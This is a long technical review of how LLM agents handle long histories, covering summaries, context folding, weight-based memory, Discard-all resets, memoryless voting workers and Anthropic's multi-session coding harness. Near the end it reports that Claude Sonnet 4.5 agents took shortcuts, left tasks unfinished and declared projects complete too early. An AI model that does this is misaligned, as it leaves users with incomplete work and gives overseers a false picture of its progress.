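*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that lost a lot through compaction, whereas CompactionRL's starting model lost nothing. The model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, received the same reinforcement learning in several formats. One agent kept its full history, up to 327,000 tokens. Another had to stop at about 32,000. A third had the same small window but could summarise its history and continue up to ten times.

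A fourth agent used a method called *context folding*. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding where a program calculates refunds, and reads as many files as it needs. It then writes a short message with the result, and the harness removes the rest of the branch from the context. The agent writes this message with the subtask's purpose in view, so it can select what to keep better than a model that has to summarise everything when the window fills up.

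The table shows the percentage solved of 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, and of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Format | Search, before training | Search, after | Coding, before training | Coding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 32,000 tokens | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Full history | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
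| Folding, with extra rewards | – | 62.0 | – | 58.0 |

Before training, the agent working from summaries scored 9.2 points lower than the agent with full history in search and 6.4 points lower in coding. After training, the gaps were only 1.3 and 2.4 points, even though the full-history agent had also improved. For this model, most of the loss came from a lack of training in working from summaries. The remaining gap in search amounts to two questions, which is too few to show whether summaries still lower the score.

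None of these agents was memoryless, so it is unknown how much of the gap between no memory and full history the summaries closed. But the agent that stops at 32,000 tokens shows how well an agent does with no way to continue past that limit. Untrained summaries closed 52% of the gap between that agent and full history in search and 45% in coding. With training on both sides of the comparison, summaries closed 86% in search and 74% in coding.

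Folding did slightly better than summaries. With the same training, the folding agent scored 2.7 points higher than the full-history agent in search and 1.0 lower in coding, but both differences are too small to mean much. Sun and colleagues emphasise the higher scores in the last row, but those came from extra rewards that the full-history agent did not receive. The algorithm penalised the folding agent for filling its main context, straying from a subtask and making failed tool calls. At least the last penalty could also have helped the full-history agent.

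Under ordinary training with the plain reward, the share of coding runs that the folding agent finished within its limit fell from 78% to 61%. With the extra rewards, it rose to 96%, and the agent's main context shrank from about 49,000 tokens to 9,000. Agents may therefore need more guidance than a single pass or fail at the end of a long run to learn to manage their context.

### Search agents that would otherwise stop

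*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trained agents to continue from summaries, but compared them with ordinary agents that had to stop when their context window was full. Its WebSailor agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, search the web and have a window of 32,000 tokens. As the window fills, a separate model summarises the history, and the agent restarts with the question and the summary. Because the ordinary agents stop at the limit, their scores don't measure how well an agent would do with its full history. The study also didn't test an agent that restarts without a summary.

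Even without training the agents, the choice of summary writer had a large effect on scores. Averaged across the three agents and three search benchmarks, summaries by Qwen3-30B added 0.6 points over stopping. Wu and colleagues then trained that model to imitate more than 9,000 summaries written with the help of GPT-OSS-120B, and the gain rose to 4.5 points. Summaries by GPT-OSS-120B added 7.2 points. The summary writer also reasons about the evidence and suggests what to search for next, so a large model that writes summaries for a 3-billion-parameter agent does part of the agent's task.

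Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the agents, but not the summary writer, on 1,000 questions. Agents that practised with summaries averaged 4.4 points more than untrained agents with the same summary writer. The paper's abstract gives a further gain of 8.2%, but its tables do not appear to support that figure. Agents trained without summaries but given them later averaged 2.0 points more than the untrained agents. A little under half of the gain therefore came from general practice at searching, and the rest from practice with summaries.

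The advantage of summarizing over stopping shrank as the window grew. With another agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, summaries raised the score on the BrowseComp search benchmark from 27.7% to 34.5% in a window of 32,000 tokens, but only from 42.2% to 44.5% in one of 128,000. We would expect this if summaries help mainly by letting an agent continue, since an agent with a large window is less likely to run out of room. Summaries still benefit a developer with a small window, but these results do not show that an agent works better from a summary than from the full record.

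### Rewriting a small memory at every step

Two other methods start summarizing before the context window is full. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a question and then a long text in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, it rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens, and it never sees that piece again. At the end, it answers from the memory alone. Training applies the reward for a correct answer to every earlier rewrite.

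The test questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the experimenters hid those articles among unrelated ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right when it read the whole text, when it read only the eight articles a search ranked highest, and after training with MemAgent.

| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
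| Whole text, untrained | 52.3 | 32.8 | 1.6 | – |
| Eight retrieved articles, untrained | 75.0 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |

MemAgent lost only about 9 points as the text grew 500-fold, although its training texts had at most 60,000 tokens. The untrained model given the whole text accepted only 120,000 tokens of input, so its score at 896,000 tokens is weak evidence about memory. It also trailed MemAgent by 29 points at 7,000 tokens, when the text easily fit in its window, so much of MemAgent's lead did not come from that input limit. MemAgent may have learned to find the right facts among distracting ones, and a search tool gave an untrained model most of the same benefit.

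Yu and colleagues did not train a model to read the whole text, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the memory. Without training, the memory procedure beat reading the whole text but got worse as the text grew. On a second set of texts, which were shorter, it helped little or made results worse. Training clearly improved how the model used its memory. The task also favours summaries, because the model knows the question before it starts reading.

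A trained model can still fill its memory with the wrong things. In one failed run, the question was about the company where Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. By the 60th piece, the memory already held a lot of irrelevant material. The model identified the relevant fact in piece 289, but tried to add it to the end of a full memory, where the length limit cut it off. The model later tidied the memory and made room for the second fact it needed, but it no longer had the first.

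In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to an agent that searches as it goes. At each turn, the model rewrites a short account that combines its notes and its reasoning, and the harness deletes older turns. Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on pairs of questions that it had to answer together, then tested it on sets of up to 16. The table shows the average number of exactly correct answers per set.

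| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1's format, untrained | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| MEM1 (7B) | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |

The untrained 7B model did essentially as well with short notes as with its full history, so the history was of little use to it. The paper highlights that MEM1 did 3.5 times as well as the 14B model on 16 questions, but MEM1 answered only about two of the 16 correctly, and the larger model did worse on 16 questions than on two. The larger model's context peaked at under 4,000 tokens on average, far too few to fill a modern context window, so it must have failed for some reason other than lack of space.

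The study included no agent trained on the same pairs of questions with its full history. The closest substitutes are two agents that other teams had trained with full history on single questions. On single questions about Wikipedia, those agents got 44.5% and 41.9% right, and MEM1 got 40.5%. MEM1's short notes mainly saved tokens on that test.

The notes can lower the score of a model that was not trained to use them when the task involves many small decisions. In WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-4o's average score fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when it switched from full history to MEM1's format. After training in that format, the 7B model scored 70.9 with a context of about 800 tokens. AgentLM-13B, which other researchers had trained for agent tasks, kept its full history and scored 70.8 with about 2,400 tokens. The two models differ in size and training, so this is not a controlled comparison.

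### Memory in the weights

All of these methods keep the past as text, which the model has to read again at every step. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead stores past sessions as a small adjustment to the model's weights. It does the necessary training in advance, so adding a session later takes only one pass through a network.

One network reads a session and compresses it into a block of numbers of fixed size. A second combines this block with what RPMem has stored from earlier sessions. A third turns the result into a *low-rank adapter*, a compact set of changes to the weights of the model that talks to the user. During training, the first and third networks learn to make the adapted model respond without the session as the ordinary model would respond with the session in its context. The second network learns from questions about past sessions how much old information to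 keep. Its update rule is

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot q_t$$

where *h* is the stored memory, *q* is the new session and *z* is a set of values between 0 and 1, one for each number in the memory. A value of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old number and takes 10% from the new one. Over many sessions, that would wear away old information much as repeated summaries do, but RPMem can set *z* close to 1 for the numbers it needs to preserve.

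Zhao and colleagues tested RPMem with Qwen3-8B on PERMA, which asks about user preferences that develop over several sessions. RPMem scored 85.5%, compared with 72.5% for the same model with the full history in its context. Across five models, RPMem scored 6 to 20 points higher than the better of the full-history and no-history conditions. This again compares a trained system with an untrained one, because RPMem was trained on data from other users in the same benchmark to choose what to keep. A Qwen3-8B trained to answer from the full history would be a fairer comparison.

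Text memory did better over short conversations. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model still follows a preference after unrelated conversation, a text-based system called LightMem scored 81.3% after 10 turns and RPMem scored 69.8%. After 300 turns, LightMem had fallen to 73.5% and RPMem had risen to 74.8%. That 1.3-point gap between the two systems is small enough to be chance.

RPMem's memory takes up no room in the context and does not grow with the number of sessions. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the stored memory still works once the third network has learned to produce adapters for the new model. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that text remains valuable when a question needs precise evidence or a source. Text is also easier to correct. If a summary leaves out the user's request to keep the subscriptions code on the old library, a developer can see the omission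 and put the sentence back. If the same instruction were missing from a block of numbers, the developer could probably tell only from what the agent does.

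## Fresh starts that match or beat one long run

Some agents do better after the harness erases their history. The clearest cases come from web search, which is surprising because a search leaves no files for the agent to consult. In CompAct-Bench, search agents with no history failed most of their tasks, but they also had a strict limit on actions. When a search agent can take hundreds of steps, losing its history can leave its score unchanged or even raise it.

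### Clearing a search agent's history

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions whose answers an agent must find on the web. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes what happens when runs get too long for the context window. The model could read 128,000 tokens, and at least a fifth of the test cases went over that limit. With its full history, it scored 51.4%. DeepSeek tried three ways of making room whenever the context was 80% full:

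- **Summary.** The agent continues from a summary of the run so far. It scored up to 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps.
- **Discard-75%.** The harness deletes the first three quarters of the tool calls.
- **Discard-all.** The harness deletes every earlier tool call. The agent scored 67.6%.

The agent with its full history scored 16.2 points lower than the Discard-all agent, which kept none of its tool calls, so the memory gap here is negative. Part of that difference is unrelated to forgetting, because the full-history agent had to stop when its context window was full, while the Discard-all agent could continue. However, summaries also let an agent continue, and Discard-all scored 7.4 points higher than summaries did.

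Other developers have since used resets to get their own BrowseComp scores. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K2.5* lists scores with and without context management, and a footnote reproduced by the model host DeepInfra identifies the method as Discard-all. *GLM-5* (2026) combines two methods. Its harness replaces all but the latest five tool outputs with a placeholder, which alone raised the score to 62.0%. If the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens, the harness clears the whole tool history. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that restarts from the original question and a minimal description of the task.

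| Model | Full history | With resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 16.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5 (resets and placeholders) | 55.3 | 75.9 | 20.6 |
| QuarkMedSearch | 47.0 | 57.6 | 10.6 |

Developers reported these scores themselves, and they have reason to publish the setting that works best. GLM-5's team chose the 32,000-token threshold by trying several values, which would inflate the score if they used BrowseComp questions to choose it. Developers have continued to use Discard-all as context windows have grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept it for BrowseComp with a model that can read a million tokens, in a test that allowed 512,000. *Jais 3* (2026) also uses it, clearing the history at 95,000 tokens.

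"Discard-all" refers to procedures that delete different amounts of context. Some harnesses keep only the original question, which leaves the agent with no memory of its earlier work. Others delete the tool outputs but keep the agent's reasoning, so it still has a rough record of what it has tried.

### Fewer answers, but more of them right

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, tested the strict version, in which only the user's question survives. They split an agent's success rate into two parts:

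$$P(\text{success}) = \eta \times \rho$$

Here η is the probability that the agent gives a final answer before it runs out of turns or context, and ρ is the probability that an answer it gives is right. A reset makes each stretch of work shorter, so the agent is less likely to finish within any one stretch. But it gets several tries. If it finishes a stretch with probability *e* and has room for *N* stretches, then

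$$\eta \approx 1 - (1 - e)^N$$

If an agent has a 20% chance of finishing in each stretch, it has a 67% chance of finishing within five. Resets perform better if the loss in η is smaller than the gain in ρ from working in a short context.

The table shows the percentage of 200 BrowseComp questions that three open-weight models answered correctly. Each method that shortens the context had up to 400 turns.

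| Model | Full history | Summary | Last five turns | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch 30B | 48.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

Resets raised scores by 10 to 14.5 points over keeping the full history, which independently confirms DeepSeek's result. The gain was less than 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

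Feng and colleagues also looked separately at the hard questions, those on which every method had to cut the context at least once. These are a better test of how much a summary helps, because on other questions the agent may never need one.

| Model and number of questions | Method | Answers given | Right answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (122) | Reset | 51 | 35 | 297 |
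| | Summary | 68 | 35 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (73) | Reset | 40 | 24 | 268 |
| | Summary | 72 | 22 | 132 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch 30B (45) | Reset | 11 | 9 | 341 |
| | Summary | 35 | 9 | 216 |

Agents that were reset with no memory gave 68 right answers and 34 wrong ones, while agents with summaries gave 66 right and 109 wrong. The summaries reduced the number of turns, by about half for DeepSeek-V3.2. At least for these models, resets are the better choice when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

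This also explains why CompAct-Bench found such a large benefit from summaries in search. Its agents had a limit on actions, and often finished only if a summary saved them turns. An agent with 400 turns has enough turns to find the same pages again.

The formula for η treats the stretches as independent, which is too generous. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) gives a more careful version. If *q*ⱼ is the probability that attempt *j* fails given that all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

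$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N} q_j$$

An agent that has failed a question twice will probably fail it a third time, so *q*ⱼ tends to rise and later resets help less. The same paper points out that a reset discards evidence the agent must combine across stretches. If the agent needs one fact from step 20 and another from step 200, a harness that clears the context between those steps makes the question harder.

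*LoHoSearch* (2026), whose questions require longer searches than BrowseComp's, may show this limit. Resets combined with an answer-checking step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 on LoHoSearch, to 16.8%. *LoHoSearch* attributes the smaller gain to longer chains of reasoning. But the model started from about 10%, so its score still rose by about two thirds, and an unknown part of both gains came from the checking step.

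### Errors that breed errors

An agent's history can hurt its performance when it contains the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with tasks that need no planning. The model receives the plan and all the knowledge it needs, and only has to carry out the steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

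$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% per-step accuracy this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the manageable task ten times as long.

The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it does not. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their earlier ones, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. To separate this from the effect of a long context, they edited the history to set the share of wrong answers. Larger models were no more resistant, but letting the model think before it answered reduced the effect.

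Agents built on 2026 models usually think between steps, so they should be less prone to copying errors in arithmetic. But a record of failed steps in their context still seems to hurt them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3.5. As a search went on, the agents increasingly gave up or submitted an answer they admitted they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps ended this way more often. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, since they lead to both fruitless steps and failure, but these endings were also common among failed runs on questions that the same model usually got right.

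The table shows how two of the models did on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five runs. In this version of Discard-all, the harness deletes all tool outputs except the latest. "Gave up" includes wrong answers that the agent was unsure of.

| Model | Method | Right (%) | Gave up (%) | No answer (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
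| | Discard-all | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| | Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Full history | 33.8 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| | Discard-all | 46.0 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 46.3 |
| | Summary at 32,000 tokens | 49.0 | 1.4 | 41.6 | 62.8 |

Shortening the history made both agents keep searching, but much of the extra searching didn't produce a correct answer. With summaries, Qwen3.5 gave up on 51 fewer questions in every hundred but got only about 12 more right. Most of the rest ran to the 100-turn limit with no answer. Discard-all also raised Qwen3.5's share of confident wrong answers, the outcomes missing from the table, from about 12% to 19%.

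### Conversations that go wrong early

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) found a similar problem in ordinary chat. The researchers split each task's complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39% lower than when the model received everything at once. The models tended to offer a full solution too early, based on guesses about what the user had not yet said, and then failed to abandon it.

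Models kept about 95% of their original score when the experimenters put the same pieces into a single opening message, so splitting the instructions was not the main problem. Restating every instruction at the end of the long conversation recovered only part of the loss. The model had all the instructions in both cases, but in the long conversation it also had its own earlier attempts in front of it. The researchers therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect their requirements and start a new conversation.

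That advice depends on the user, or a model acting for the user, restating everything that matters in the new conversation. Without the earlier messages or this restatement, the model would have only a fragment of the task.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduced the drop in a range of models. Their result implies that the drop had not gone away, but it doesn't show how large it is in the newest models.

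### Long contexts without mistakes

A long history can lower a model's score even when everything in it is correct. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In one experiment, the models answered LongMemEval questions about past conversations better when given about 300 tokens of relevant passages than when given the full conversations of about 113,000 tokens. Chroma makes a database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in selective retrieval.

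The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* cites Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, who said a model has to divide its attention across all the tokens it receives. Irrelevant text therefore takes attention away from relevant text.

Whoever selected the passages in Chroma's test already knew the question, so a summary written in advance would usually do worse.

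Whether 2026 models still have this weakness depends on the task. *GLM-5* reports that accuracy falls substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens in web search. But Claude Opus 4.8 made very few errors when Tirmazi and colleagues had it look up addresses in a much longer list. Current models can apparently find an exact match in a very long text but still reason poorly about a long, messy search.

### When to keep the history

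An agent's history usually contains both useful and misleading information. Feng and colleagues describe a search in which DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to identify someone connected with a rapper. By turn 23 it had pursued several wrong names, including Lil Durk, and had just found a promising clue about another rapper, $tupid Young. A reset lost the clue and sent the agent back to a broad search. A summary preserved the Lil Durk theory, since most of the history was about him. Keeping only the last few turns preserved the clue and dropped the wrong theory, and the agent soon found the answer.

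Their system, AgentSwing, tries all three methods in separate copies of the agent whenever the context fills up. Each copy works for three more turns, and then the model picks the most promising one to continue. This raised the BrowseComp scores to between 60.0% and 62.5%, 2.5 to 7.5 points above the best single method for each model. Choosing among the three at random did no better than the best single method. The benefit therefore came from judging when to forget, which the agent could do well only after seeing a little of what followed.

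*SwarmResearch* (2026) divides memory between coding agents for a similar reason. "Explorer" agents start with the current files and an empty context, which makes them more likely to try a different approach from the one that produced those files. "Optimizer" agents inherit the conversation of the agent whose work they are improving. Only a coordinating agent sees summaries of every attempt. This design addresses a problem with shared memory, where all the agents learn of the best solution so far and abandon their own ideas to work on it.

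### A million steps without memory

If an agent's own history makes its errors multiply, a developer can go further and give every step to a new agent. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

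A model that gets 99.8% of moves right would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle alone, because 0.998 multiplied by itself a million times is effectively zero. To have an even chance of a perfect run, it would need to average no more than one error in about 1.5 million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues closed this gap by voting. Several workers propose the next move separately, and the system accepts a move once it has *k* more votes than any other. The system also throws out replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these are signs of a confused worker. If the workers are right with probability *p* and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability

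$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to a worker that is right 99.8% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that an accepted move is wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 500 times rarer, so a small lead is enough even for a very long task. With a lead of three, the system needs slightly more than three votes per move on average, or about 3.2 million model calls in total.

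The calculation works only if one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Having no memory helps because a worker that never sees the earlier moves cannot be influenced by a pattern of errors in them, which prevents self-conditioning. But workers with the same weights can still make the same mistakes. If most of them get a particular move wrong, voting makes the wrong move nearly certain.

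The workers have no memory, but each one receives the position of every disc, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, then passes on the new position. That message is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a record of the first million moves could not improve the next one. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do without their history when someone can write down the complete state in a few lines. It doesn't establish this for a code repository, where the state includes reasons and promises that nobody has written down.

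Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Proposed moves match exactly when workers agree, but workers that fix the same bug may write quite different code.

Developers can use a looser version for tasks that don't divide so neatly. A main agent hands out subtasks, and each worker starts with only its instructions and returns a short result, so the main agent has to write good instructions. Kimi says that K2.5 can direct up to 100 such workers. According to the model card, K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with this arrangement, compared with 74.9% for one agent with resets. Xia and colleagues found that delegating subtasks was the best of seven methods for Qwen3.5, averaging 64.9% over three search benchmarks, but the worst for GLM-4.7, at 57.5%.

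### Many short attempts in 2024

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared short and long attempts in *RE-Bench* (2024). The benchmark has seven machine-learning research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster, each with a continuous score. METR let the agents split a time budget into separate attempts and counted the best result. For agents of that time, many attempts of half an hour or two hours scored better than one attempt of eight hours.

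With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts built on what they had learned, while the agents gained mostly from another chance at a lucky start.

The tasks favoured restarts because the agent could score its own attempts and easily choose the best one. In web search, the agent has no score to show which of eight answers is right.

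The hours-long runs by Salle and colleagues suggest that agents can now use a long run much better, although PaperBench scores still levelled off early. RE-Bench found an advantage for half-hour attempts with 2024 agents, so that result is not a good guide to how developers should divide a day of work now.

### Whether restarts only win by spending more

An agent that restarts usually does more work, and more work tends to raise scores. Xia and colleagues found that resetting with Discard-all increased Qwen3.5's tool calls on BrowseComp by 88% and GLM-4.7's by 67%. On xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, GLM-4.7 made 42% more calls but didn't improve, scoring 55.4% with resets and 56.0% without. Feng and colleagues found that resets and other ways of shortening the context helped little when the agent had few turns, and sometimes did worse than keeping the full history. The gains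 from restarting therefore depend partly on extra work, because the agent has to do enough of it to make up for what the reset erased.

But the full-history agent could not have used the same extra work. Qwen3.5 stopped after an average of 22 tool calls, although it had 100 turns available. Shortening the history did far more to keep the agents searching than telling them to continue. When the experimenters told agents that had given up to keep searching, up to twice per run, the share of failures of this kind fell only from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7.

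A fairer comparison is with several independent attempts and a rule for choosing among their answers. This is also a way of working without memory, because each attempt starts from nothing. Xia and colleagues ran the full-history agent eight times per question, removed the attempts in which it gave up or was unsure, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5's BrowseComp score rose from 35.0% to 62.3%, but this required about 174 calls per question (eight attempts at 21.7 calls each).

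They then compared context methods with independent attempts at equal numbers of tool calls, and also combined the context methods with repeated attempts. The best context method did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where agents often give up. Independent attempts did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where agents give up less. DeepSeek's own comparison favours resets more clearly, because Discard-all scored about as well as independent attempts in significantly fewer steps. It probably needed fewer because an agent that resets can stop as soon as it finds an answer, while parallel attempts all run to the end.

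Counting steps also overstates the cost of resets. The harness sends the whole context with every call, so later steps in a long run cost more. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step of a 100-step run and 100,000 at the last, about 5 million in all. Splitting the same 100 steps into five runs of 20 reduces the total to about 1 million. Ten 20-step runs take twice as many steps as the long run but use less than half as many tokens. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the real saving is smaller. In tests by Feng and colleagues, agents that reset tended to use fewer tokens than the others even though they took more turns.

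## Developers' reports and long runs in practice

Commercial coding agents also use resets, although Anthropic dropped them from one of its own within months. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from the companies that build the agents. Their engineers run agents for hours on realistic work and notice early what a new model no longer needs. But the companies choose what to publish and often leave out the scores.

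### Anthropic's figures for its memory tool

In September 2025, Anthropic released two features for developers. Context editing automatically clears tool results. The memory tool lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a test of both on an internal set of search tasks. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement by 10 percentage points, to 39%.

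Anthropic does not disclose the number of tasks or the absolute scores. The wording suggests that the improvements are relative to the baseline, so the 10 points would not be percentage points of tasks solved. If the baseline agent solved 40% of the tasks, context editing would have raised its score to 51.6% and both features to 55.6%, so memory would have added four percentage points. With a baseline of 20%, it would have added about two. In either case, adding memory would have raised the score by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08).

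The baseline agent probably had some memory, since it apparently kept its full history until its context window was full. Some of the 29% may therefore come from letting the agent continue past that point. In a separate search test of 100 turns, context editing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out, and it cut token use by 84%. Anthropic reports no result for the memory tool alone. Notes may help more when the harness deletes old search results than when the agent can still read them.

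In a similar test reported in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with a memory folder and 60.4% without one. The gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 11% in relative terms, is roughly in line with the earlier result. The post does not give the number of questions or runs.

A demonstration in He's guide compares a second session with and without notes from the first. In the first session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read four of eight review articles on ageing and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. In the second, it had to compare all eight organisms. With the note, it read only the four remaining articles, finished in six turns and reached a peak context of about 173,000 tokens. Without the note, it read all eight articles, took nine turns and peaked at 334,000 tokens.

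He ran each version once and didn't grade the final comparisons, so the demonstration shows how much work the note saved but not whether it improved the comparisons. Saving work can also determine whether an agent finishes. Sonnet 4.6 can read a million tokens, so it had plenty of room with or without the note. A model limited to 200,000 tokens would have run out of space without the note unless its harness cleared some of the articles.

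He also tested what a compaction summary of about 2,800 tokens kept from the same material. It contained all three of the central facts he looked for, but none of three values from the articles' appendix tables. Finding the central facts means little, because he only searched the summary for a word or number. For the question about the shortest-lived vertebrate, that word was "killifish", which already appeared in the user's request. Losing all three table values fits the finding that summaries preserve exact numbers poorly.

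### A handoff for coding agents

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a design for coding projects that take many sessions. It compares such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. The design uses one prompt for the first session and another for all later ones.

The first session runs an "initializer agent", which sets up the project for later sessions. From a short request, such as to build a copy of the messaging app Slack, it produces a list of features, a progress file, a version-controlled code repository and a script that starts the application. The feature list records whether each feature passes its tests. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less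 likely to overwrite it. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of Claude's own website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first.

Every later session runs a "coding agent", which reads the progress file, claude-progress.txt, and the version history to learn the state of the work. Anthropic calls these records the key to starting quickly with a fresh context. The agent then makes some progress and updates the records for the next session.

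ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists the failures this design was meant to prevent: agents left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early. The feature list addresses the last problem directly, because an agent that sees 150 failing features has little reason to stop. Artem Bredikhin, a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026), credits the start-up script with ensuring that every session begins with a working application.

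Much of this handoff describes the work that remains rather than the past. The feature list and its tests show the next agent what is left to do, which it would otherwise have to work out from the code. In terms of the theory, the design makes more of the state observable, so the agent has less to remember. The progress file can preserve what tests do not show, such as a failed approach to refunds. Removing only that file would show how much it contributes.

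Anthropic later wrote that this work had raised Claude's performance "well above baseline" but did not attach a number.

### Resets that newer models didn't need

The coding agents in that design used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had relied on resets because this model tended to wrap up work early, a tendency engineers call "context anxiety". The resets made the harness more complex and increased token use and delay.

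Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, independently noticed the same behaviour. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room in its context window. Reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt helped. A simpler remedy was to turn on the model's million-token window but use only 200,000 tokens of it, after which the model worked normally.

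A reset removes old errors and irrelevant text, but it also gives the model an empty window. Cognition's remedy gave Sonnet 4.5 a larger window without erasing anything. If that was enough to restore normal behaviour, much of the benefit the model got from resets may have come from the extra apparent room. The resets would then be weak evidence that the agents worked better without their history.

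The behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic ran that model in one continuous session with automatic compaction, but still had it build one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work this way. The table shows these changes next to each model's BrowseComp score with compaction, from the April 2026 post.

| Model | Anthropic's coding harness | BrowseComp with compaction |
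|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resets with a handoff, one feature at a time | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One session with compaction, one feature at a time | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One session with compaction, no fixed division | 84% |

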